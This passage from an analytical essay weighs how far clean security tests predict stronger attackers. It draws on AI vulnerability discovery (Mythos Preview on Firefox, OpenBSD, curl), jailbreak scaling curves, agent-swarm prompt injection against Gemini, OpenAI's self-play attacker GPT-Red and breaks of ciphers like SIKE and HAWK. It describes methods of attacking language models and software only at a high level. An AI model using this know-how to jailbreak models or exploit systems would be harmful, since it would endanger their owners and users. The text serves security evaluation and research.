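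Anthropic also compared how well the two models could exploit known flaws. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into a working exploit only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a web page that has been taken over, so these exploits alone would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

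Both models started from the same flaws, so this difference came entirely from their ability to exploit them. That ability grew much faster than any owner could have inferred from Opus 4.6's failures. An owner who saw Opus 4.6 fail nearly every time might reasonably have delayed the repairs.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Since 1998, the operating system OpenBSD had contained a flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw depended on two mistakes in the code that handles connections. One was normally harmless, and the other was in a step the program seemed unable to reach, so a reviewer who noticed either mistake had good reason to dismiss it. Mythos Preview found how the first mistake made the second reachable.

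This flaw was present for most of the period in which Ozment and Schechter found reports of old OpenBSD flaws becoming less frequent, but one flaw hardly changes that trend.

Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, which produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Spread over the 240 hours that the three testers spent on the login server, that would be about $83 an hour, so an ordinary company could afford a search of this size. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The flaw was the most serious one these runs found, and it lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

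The same assessment found the FFmpeg flaw, in a line of code that fuzzers had run more than five million times. The code misbehaves only if a single video frame is divided into tens of thousands of pieces, and ordinary video uses a handful. A fuzzer can run the line millions of times without producing such a frame, but someone reading the code can work out what happens when the count gets too high. The number of runs was therefore a poor measure of how well the line had been tested.

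Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, and they think an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it. It is still good evidence about the earlier tests, because a fuzzer records any crash, serious or not. But the researchers chose these cases as interesting examples from the small share of flaws that maintainers had already repaired, so the cases show that such flaws can survive decades of testing but not how many do.

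### radare2 and curl

In some projects, an earlier AI tool had already searched the code. One is radare2, a toolkit for taking programs apart to see how they work. It has more than a million lines of code, mostly maintained by one person as a hobby. That maintainer, pancake, had used fuzzers, memory checkers and other analysis tools for years (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). Early in 2026, pancake also fixed everything found through early access to OpenAI's security program, Daybreak.

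In October the maintainer signed radare2 up for OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's system to search open-source software for flaws. About two weeks later, 372 reports arrived, each with a way to reproduce the problem. The maintainer found no false alarms among them and fixed about 200 in four days. A search for similar mistakes in nearby code expanded the list to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

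The model was one of several possible differences between the two searches. The maintainer gives much of the credit for the second search to Anthropic's harness, the program around the model, which runs radare2 with a memory checker and confirms each finding. A detailed prompt written with help from an OpenAI model may also have directed the search toward obscure parts of the code. Some of the code may have been added after the first search.

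The results were very different for curl, a widely used library for transferring data over the internet. It is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

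OSS Scanner later searched curl too. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, had rated six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

Clean results from weaker testers predicted the stronger tester's result fairly well for curl and very badly for radare2. This supports the weaker version of premise 4 in the argument for the assurance gap. In that version, a null result can count for more when something links the flaws that testers can find to the ones they can't. For curl, that link may be its long and varied auditing. But two projects are too few to establish a rule, and the owner of another program would have to guess whether it was more like curl or radare2.

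### Project Glasswing's totals

Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October, according to company figures reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical severity. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some of its partners, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

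Outsiders can check only the findings that Anthropic lists publicly. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's ledger for open-source software contained 37,966 findings on November 2, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of real attacks using only two of them.

Few flaws have been fixed partly because too few people are available to review them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic had confirmed further flaws that it had not sent to maintainers because neither its own staff nor its partners could review them fast enough. The number of fixes is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws the model found, although maintainers may also be leaving some unfixed because they don't matter much.

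Closer checking has lowered the severity estimates. In April, outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. By May, security firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating, so a realistic count of serious flaws would be more than a third lower than the model's own.

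Even a precise total would not show how much earlier tests had missed, because some of this code may never have been thoroughly tested. Flaws found in the OSS-Fuzz targets, OpenBSD and FFmpeg are better evidence of what tests miss, because all of that software had already had years of serious testing.

### Capability or effort

Epoch AI's review, published in June, assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It was unclear how much the model improved the discovery of flaws in practice. The number of serious flaws published by 21 organizations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using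 the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as many runs.

There is good evidence for this objection. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. When Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, ran other leading models in the same harness, the models found a fair number of the same bugs but fell short when they had to combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. The startup AISLE found that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though AISLE already knew which flaws to look for.

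Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of certain servers from anywhere on the internet. Carlini and colleagues describe the flaw as relatively simple and suggest that a model can search every important file, including those people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. If so, the flaw may have lasted 17 years because nobody looked carefully in the right place, rather than because it was too hard for human reviewers to find.

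Experts who have looked at the evidence disagree about whether Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls that claim "just not true" and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. XBOW, which sells automated attack testing, described the model as "substantially better than prior models at finding vulnerability candidates" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

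What an owner should do next depends on whether the earlier testers could have found the flaws they missed. If they could, more testing of the same kind would probably have found them; if not, only a different tester would have helped. Either way, the earlier tests' failure to find these flaws was weaker evidence of security than it looked, because an attacker can buy more runs as well as a better model.

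A stronger tester may also miss flaws that a weaker one finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to search new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, the AI system BigSleep found 45 flaws that led to repairs, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only a quarter of the flaws overlapped by one count, and about 60% by another. Google would therefore have lost some protection if it had replaced Fuzzilli with BigSleep.

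### Twenty-one known logic bugs

Giving different models the same task and method is one way to separate capability from effort. Anthropic did this in December 2026 for logic bugs, which occur when a program breaks a rule about how it should behave. For example, a login server might let someone skip the password check. Such a bug may not crash the program, so a fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) attributes the difficulty of finding these bugs partly to the rules often being implicit.

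*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers collected 21 logic bugs that people had already found in four open-source projects and gave each model the code as it was before the fix. Each model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It succeeded if any input made the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently.

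The model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reading and testing the code, and eight by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. It found none by directing a fuzzer or using symbolic execution. When the researchers told it which rule each program was supposed to follow, the first two methods turned up 20 and 21 bugs, nearly all of them. The main difficulty was therefore working out what each program was meant to do.

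The researchers repeated the code-reading test on nine models without stating the rules. The results for four of them can be used to estimate how strongly a clean review would have indicated that a program had no logic bug. The estimates assume that a company initially sees a 50% chance of a logic bug in its program, that any such bug is typical of these 21, and that the model raises no false alarms.

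| Model | Bugs found, out of 21 | Belief in a bug after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 43.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 | 32.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 22.2% |

A clean review by Sonnet 4.5 was almost no evidence that the software was free of bugs. Opus 4.5 missed at least ten of the 15 bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Even if an attacker could use only those 15, a clean review by Opus 4.5 would have lowered the belief that the software had such a bug only from 50% to 40%. A clean review by Mythos 5.2 is much better evidence, but Mythos 5.2 still missed six bugs that people had found.

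These results support the view that newer models are better at finding bugs, and do not just get more runs. But the sample is small, and some bugs had been public for years, so newer models may have learned about them in training. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code, but a model might use something it cannot recall when asked. The table also overstates how well a stronger attacker would do, because somebody had already found all 21 bugs.

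In a separate search, the researchers found previously undisclosed logic bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run, and Caliptra, a security component for computer chips. Because these bugs had not been disclosed, no AI model could have learned about them from training data.

### Targets that held in April

Some hardened targets resisted Mythos Preview. It found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. But after several thousand scans it had not turned any of these into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defense. Nearly a dozen times, it did combine flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not build a working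 exploit for it.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Claude Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. However, in three of ten attempts, it completed the entire attack on one of the institute's simulated networks, which no other model had done.

In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had built by combining flaws. One succeeded against Linux, which had held out at first, and ran the attacker's code remotely without the user having to do anything. The others affected Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) notes that these were laboratory tests and that the reported flaws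 now have patches.

The comparison with April isn't exact, because the researchers may have worked longer on Linux or attacked a different part of it. The result still matches what the likelihood-ratio formula predicts. After several thousand failed scans, it was already unlikely that Mythos Preview was missing an attack it could have built, and more failed scans would have revealed little about attacks it couldn't build.

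The same limit applies to a clean result from the strongest model available today. If the company has Mythos 5.2 search its login server thoroughly and the model finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that attackers using the same model, or a weaker one of the same kind, won't find a flaw either, as long as they don't search much harder than the company did. The model could still have missed a flaw by mistake. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes an AI reviewer that approved a safety check in image-processing code because the logic looked sound, but overlooked a special case that skipped the check's comparison.

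The company has much less evidence about attackers with a better model. It cannot test its server with an unreleased model, and a clean result can become outdated even if nobody changes the server. Less than seven months passed between the two Linux results.

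## Predicting a stronger attacker's success from weaker ones

The company might be able to predict how well a future AI model would attack its login server, even though it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It would score the capability of a series of attackers, from weak to strong, and run them all against the same defense. It would then plot their success rates against their scores and draw a curve through the points. Extending the curve past the strongest attacker would give a forecast for the future model.

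Unlike a null result, forecasts based on weaker attackers would, if they worked, provide evidence linking the flaws testers can find to the ones they can't. But these forecasts require some of the weaker attackers to succeed. If they all fail, the company cannot tell whether a slightly stronger attacker would start to succeed.

### A curve from 600 pairs of models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, drew curves like this for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned 22 models with public weights to stop them refusing to attack, then tested them against 29 target models, more than 600 pairs in all. The attackers used four published methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and each pair's success rate was that of its best method.

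The capability score was the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. To compare two models, the researchers converted both results to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. They called the difference the capability gap. For a typical target, they found

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The formula is a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in percentages. If attacker and target score the same on the exam, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. By the formula, that person would succeed on 11% of requests against a target that scores 95%, and on fewer than 1% against one that scores 99%. Against a target that scores 89.8%, a stronger attacker that scores 95% would succeed on 63% of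 requests, and one that scores 99% would succeed on 97%.

The best attacker in the study scored only about 62% on the exam, so these figures are far outside the data. Exam scores also can't exceed 100%, so two attackers far beyond human skill could both score close to that and still differ enormously in what they can break.

Even within the data, the curves fit some targets much better than others. They accounted for about 60% of the variation in success rates on average, but 82% for some targets and only 29% for OpenAI's o3. For Llama 2 7B, an older model with unusually heavy safety training, 48% of the results fell outside the curve's 95% range, when about 5% should have. The formula above leaves out that model and three other early Llama models because the curves fit them so badly.

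The researchers also tested their curves on models they had not used to draw them. A curve from the Qwen2.5 family of targets closely matched the results for newer targets from OpenAI and Google. But every one of those targets was more capable than every attacker, so the test showed only that the curve could predict how well weak attackers do against stronger targets. A target's owner wants to know how well strong attackers will do against the target they already have.

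Panfilov and colleagues point out that a new attack method can shift the whole curve. The ranking of methods can also change. They found that PAP was the least effective of their four methods overall, though it did relatively well against better-defended targets. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), PAP was the most effective method against the newest model.

### Predicting Gemini 4 Argon

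Google DeepMind published *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. Its results can be used to test whether weaker attackers' success predicts a stronger attacker's. The researchers had groups of 16 AI agents work together on prompt injections against models doing routine tasks in 100 made-up scenarios. An attack succeeded if it got the target model to take one particular action unrelated to its task. Google switched off the extra filters that normally protect its Gemini models, so the success rates are higher than they would be for the finished product.

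The table shows how five attackers did against Gemini 4 Argon with up to 150 attempts per scenario. The capability score comes from ExploitBench, a separate test of how well models exploit software flaws.

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 3.1% |
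| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 13.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues did not try to predict the last row from the others, but their figures make it possible. A straight line through the first four rows gives about 6%, and a straight line in log-odds, the kind Panfilov and colleagues used, gives about 16%. The true figure is 13%.

But the forecast is sensitive to how DeepSeek's result of zero is counted. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so the second calculation counts it as 0.5%. Counting it as 0.1%, which is also consistent with zero successes in 100 scenarios, raises the forecast from 16% to 29%.

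An owner with only Google's smaller models would have had even less evidence to predict from. In another set of runs, three successive versions of Gemini Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon and never succeeded. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 scenarios puts each attacker's success rate below about 3%, but the next attacker in the series reached 13%. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three Flash attackers succeeded in 24%, 23% and 27% of scenarios, which looks like a plateau, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 66%.

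Success also depended on the attempt limit and on whether the attacker could reuse strategies. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, raising the limit from 150 attempts to 320 increased its success from 13% to 34%. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies and could not save any, and in 95% when it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. A curve based only on the attacking model's capability would give the same predicted success rate with and without saved strategies.

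Some researchers instead extend curves along the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines a method that tries many variations of a prompt until one works. Earlier work had found that success followed a fixed power law, a simple formula that would let a tester forecast the result of many attempts from a few. The new experiments, on mid-sized open models, did not support that finding. They also suggest that a bend in the earlier curves may have come from the limited set of test prompts, particularly the hardest ones.

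### GPT-Red

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curves might not apply to a model trained specifically to attack, because it could be much better at attacking than its exam result suggests. OpenAI has since trained such a model, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It started from GPT-5.5 and learned mainly prompt injection through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train against each other. OpenAI rewarded the attacker whenever it stayed within the rules and made a defending model misbehave, and rewarded the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main products.

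SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it out. It did considerably better, though still worse than GPT-Red, when it could practice on the target first, as GPT-Red could. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

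GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI mixed in ordinary training to preserve its general abilities. The two models would probably get similar exam scores, so a curve that predicts attack success from those scores would give nearly the same forecast for both.

An attacker with a high success rate can still miss many kinds of attack. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-Red is not better than human red-teamers in every way, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. It has also had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over a long conversation, and jailbreaks. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders.

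OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% in the contest scenarios. This figure is a poor guide to how well other attackers would do, because a model trained against one attacker should do well against that attacker. OpenAI also kept some kinds of task and attack out of the training. On those, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, which is probably a better indication of how it would handle something new.

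### Same skills, different priorities

Attackers can also differ in their goals. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network on which researchers compare AI defenders. A defender loses points when users cannot work or reach services and when the attacker disrupts a machine, so scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested the field's two reference defenders against the standard attacker and against a new one they wrote. The new attacker could take the same actions as the standard one but chose them with different probabilities. For example, after fully taking over a machine in an unexplored part of the network, the standard attacker spends half its moves looking for other machines, while the new one spends 5% on that and nearly all the rest on disruption. The new attacker also tends to return to machines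 it already controls.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Attacker focused on disruption |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL | −136 | −843 |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points to the new attacker as they did in the standard test. The standard test correctly predicted that H-MARL would do better than KEEP, but it badly underestimated how much either could lose. The researchers set the new attacker's priorities by hand and did not search for the most damaging ones, so a real adversary might do more damage. A curve based on skill would not have predicted the larger losses, because the two attackers have the same skills.

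Small differences in these scores may be noise. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 simulated episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while first and second place on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.

A perfect score can be just as uninformative. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested a deliberately minimal defense that blocked nothing over thirty rounds but still had a 100% success rate, because the model behind it refused every attack by itself.

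### Attack classes missing from the test

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, give a simple inequality for tests that leave out some kinds of attack. Let C be the set of all attack classes and S the classes that a test includes. For each class c, let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker who uses only that class. Then

lowest R(c) in S ≥ lowest R(c) in C

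Adding classes can lower a target's worst result but cannot raise it. If a target survives 90%, 80% and 70% of scenarios in three tested classes, its worst result is 70%. If it would survive only 20% in an untested fourth class, its true worst result is 20%. Leaving out classes can therefore overstate a target's robustness but cannot understate it.

Even the lowest R(c) over all classes can overstate robustness, because a real attacker can switch between classes. If two classes each break 30% of scenarios, with no overlap, the target survives 70% of scenarios against either class alone but only 40% against an attacker who uses both.

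A general search may not cover every class of attack well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one particular class. The general attacker could also use that class, but evidently did not use it as effectively. They also cite an experiment in which developers trained a model on attacks that clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of attacks from a family the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

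The paper's own program, AutoPI, tries every entry in a published list of 132 ways to build a prompt injection, grouped into six classes. This makes it much harder to overlook a known class, but the list cannot include a class nobody has discovered.

An invented example shows how a new class affects a forecast. Suppose the company gives its employees an AI assistant that reads their email, and tests it on 1,000 scenarios with four AI attackers whose capability scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The odds of success almost exactly double with every ten points, so the company extends the pattern and predicts that an attacker with a score of 50 will succeed in 24.2% of scenarios.

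Suppose this fifth attacker has discovered a new class of attack that works in 60% of scenarios, independently of whether the old classes work there. The attacker fails only where the old classes and the new one all fail, which is 0.758 × 0.4, or 30.3% of scenarios.

| Capability score | Success given by the curve | Actual success, old classes only | Actual success, all classes the attacker knows |
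|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 50 | 24.2% | 24.2% | 69.7% |

The curve still fits the first four attackers perfectly, and it correctly predicts how well the fifth would do with the old methods. If the company had calculated a margin of error from the number of scenarios, it would have expected a result between about 22% and 27%. That margin accounts for sampling error but not for the effect of the new class.

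### What would make a forecast credible

The best way for forecasters to avoid fooling themselves is to publish the forecast before anyone runs the stronger attacker. Someone who already knows the result can pick whichever calculation comes closest to it. In the Gemini example, reasonable choices gave forecasts from 6% to 29%. Registering the forecast in advance would fix those choices, along with the capability score, the attack methods, the number of attempts and what counts as a success.

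Researchers can start checking before the next model arrives by setting aside the strongest attacker they have, fitting the curve to the weaker ones, and seeing how well it predicts the one they left out. They can repeat this for earlier generations of models. The attackers they set aside should include some that were trained to attack, like GPT-Red, and some with unusual priorities, like the one in the CAGE 4 audit. The tests should also cover sudden improvements, such as the jump in writing Firefox exploits from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, because that is when an owner most needs the method to work.

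The margin of error should be based on how far these forecasts missed, because a close fit to the old points doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In the invented example, the fit was perfect, but the forecast was wrong by about 45 percentage points.

A group needs many forecasts to show that its stated margin is right. Suppose it publishes ten forecasts, each with a range that is supposed to contain the result 95% of the time, and all ten are correct. If the ranges contained the result only 74% of the time, the group would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. It would need 59 correct forecasts in a row to rule out, with the same confidence, that its ranges were less reliable than it claimed. Forecasts about closely related models tend to succeed or fail together, so in practice the group would need more.

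A good record would justify some confidence in the next forecast of the same kind. If the group has always predicted one generation ahead, its record is evidence about the next generation and much weaker evidence about the tenth. Nobody yet has an attacker far beyond human skill to hold out as a test of whether the curve still predicts success at that level.

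## Ciphers that survive years of public attack

Few defenses have a longer record of attacks than ciphers do. Cryptographers have been publishing designs and trying to break one another's since the 1970s, and the field now has far more people and better methods. The company's login server relies on their work to agree on a secret key with each employee's browser, prove its identity with a digital signature, and encrypt passwords in transit, using a different algorithm for each. The company has never tested these algorithms. It trusts them because people outside the company have tried to break them for decades and failed. That is also a null result, but it is much stronger evidence than three testers can produce in two weeks.

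### Open designs and open contests

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and publish everything except the key, so every tester has white-box access from the first day. Since 1997, NIST has run open contests for new standards. Fifteen ciphers entered the first, and for two years their designers and other cryptographers tried to break them. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and adopted it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The contest for the hash function SHA-3 drew 64 entries in 2008 and ended in 2012. A third contest, for post-quantum cryptography (algorithms that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers), began in 2016 and produced its first standards in 2024.

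These contests reward successful attacks. Entrants gain by eliminating a rival's entry, and a young researcher can build a career on one good attack. Some sponsors also offer money. From 1991 to 2007, RSA Laboratories offered prizes for factoring large numbers, and Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, one of the post-quantum entries. But an intelligence agency with a working attack would gain far more by keeping it secret than by claiming a prize.

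### Measuring how close the attackers have come

When the three testers fail to break into the login server, the company doesn't learn whether they nearly succeeded. Cryptographers can learn how close they are to breaking a cipher by attacking weakened versions of it. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and someone who can't break all ten can try a version with five, then six. The cipher's security margin is the number of rounds it has beyond the most that any known attack can break.

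Any method that takes less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys counts as an attack, even if nobody could carry it out. By 2000 researchers had attacked seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, and they are still at seven, except for a 2011 attack on all ten that is only about four times faster than trying every key. This is better evidence than the fact that AES is unbroken, because it shows how little progress attackers have made in a quarter of a century.

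The public-key algorithm RSA would fail if someone could factor very large numbers, so its safety margin comes from the length of the key. Researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020, while the NSA asks for keys of about 3,000 bits.

A margin protects against attacks that become gradually cheaper. It can't measure the distance to an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Four designs that fell

| Design | Published | First serious warning | Practical public break |
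|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2020 | 2022 |
| SIKE | 2011 (core design) | None for the proposed versions | 2022 |

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. If an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, a signature on one file is also valid for the other. Researchers published weaknesses in both functions years before anyone produced a full collision, so people who followed the research had time to switch. Hans Dobbertin found collisions in the core of MD5 eight years before Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found them in the whole function. In 2005 Wang's team calculated that finding a SHA-1 collision would take about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the intended 2⁸⁰, and twelve years later researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced one.

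There was no such warning before SIKE was broken. NIST advanced it to another round of its post-quantum contest in early July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core. The attack broke the largest version in less than a day, so longer keys would not have helped. It used a theorem from 1997, before SIKE was designed. David Jao, one of the designers, said afterwards that somebody could have noticed the connection at any time. People had attacked the design for eleven years with full access and plenty of motivation, but they lacked an idea from a neighboring branch of mathematics.

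Rainbow, a signature scheme, had been a finalist in the same contest. Ward Beullens published an attack in February 2022 that recovered a key in a weekend on a laptop.

As with Enigma, a few famous failures can't give a failure rate. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered the contest, counted the failures among all the entries. Of the 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017, 33 (48%) had failed by 2023. Of the 48 still unbroken after the first round, 12 (25%) failed later. NIST's choices did no better, since 10 (36%) of the 28 submissions it picked for the second round failed. Bernstein counts a submission as broken once public attacks put it below the minimum security NIST asked for, so some of these attacks would still take too much computation to run. But the count misses attacks that nobody has found or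 published.

### A survival estimate

In Bernstein's figures, 36 of the 48 survivors (75%) lasted about four more years, which means roughly 7% of them were lost each year. A new design that has just survived a year of public attack might therefore have a 75% chance of lasting another four.

For a single old cipher, the company could instead use Littlewood and Strigini's formula, t₀/(t₀ + t), which gives the chance that a system that has gone t₀ years without failing will last another t years. AES has been a standard for 25 years, so its chance of lasting another ten would be 25/35, or 71%. The formula is probably too pessimistic for ciphers. It would have given the contest's survivors, after about 13 months of attack, only about a 21% chance of lasting four more years. It assumes no earlier opinion of the system, but competent people designed most of these algorithms and rejected many worse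 ideas first.

Both estimates count time in years, which makes sense only if attackers do about the same amount and kind of work each year. If AI systems instead do k years' worth of the earlier kind of attacks in each calendar year, the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + kt).

| k | Chance that AES lasts 10 more years | Chance that a contest survivor lasts 4 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 75% |
| 10 | 20% | 6% |
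| 100 | 2.4% | Close to zero |

These figures ignore AES's margin and the fact that attacks have stopped advancing, so they are not serious forecasts for AES. They do show that k matters more than the length of the record, and k cannot be determined from the record. Because k measures only the amount of work, an attacker with an idea no earlier attacker had could break a cipher quickly at any value of k, as Castryck and Decru did.

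### Attacks known only in secret

The public record also omits whatever intelligence agencies keep secret. The clearest case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed with advice from the NSA and which became a US standard in 1977. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that compares how small changes in a message spread through a cipher. It broke many designs but had little success against DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that his team had known about the method since 1974 and had strengthened DES against it, but had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

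For about 16 years, any cipher that looked safe in public might have been breakable by people who knew this method. DES's users happened to benefit from the secret, but the cipher's 56-bit key still left them exposed. Critics had called the key too short from the beginning, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried keys until it found the right one, in 56 hours.

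The lead seems to have been shorter in later cases. The NSA withdrew its first SHA hash function in 1995, two years after publishing it, and made a one-step change without explaining why. Public researchers published an attack on the original in 1998.

Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, disguised itself as a Windows update by using a Microsoft certificate that its makers had forged with an MD5 collision. Marc Stevens of CWI examined the certificate and found a form of collision attack that nobody had published. This proves that skilled cryptanalysts were working on MD5 out of public view, but not that they were years ahead, because Stevens and others had demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008. The forgery also depended on Microsoft, since part of its licensing system still signed with MD5 years after Wang's collisions.

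### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on two public designs in July 2026 by a new kind of attacker, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The attacks cost roughly $100,000 each.

HAWK, a signature scheme in NIST's current contest for additional post-quantum signatures, had survived two years and two rounds of expert review. It relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry, and Mythos Preview found one. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours. The code recovers keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge. The attack reduces the expected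 work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Breaking larger versions of HAWK is still infeasible. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security, but it would also make HAWK slower and bulkier, and its efficiency was the main reason to choose it. The attack applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and required no fundamentally new mathematics, so HAWK's human reviewers could probably have found it too.

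The person supervising the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Two copies of the model investigated the key idea. The first gave up on it as infeasible, but the second made it work, so a test with only one copy might have found nothing.

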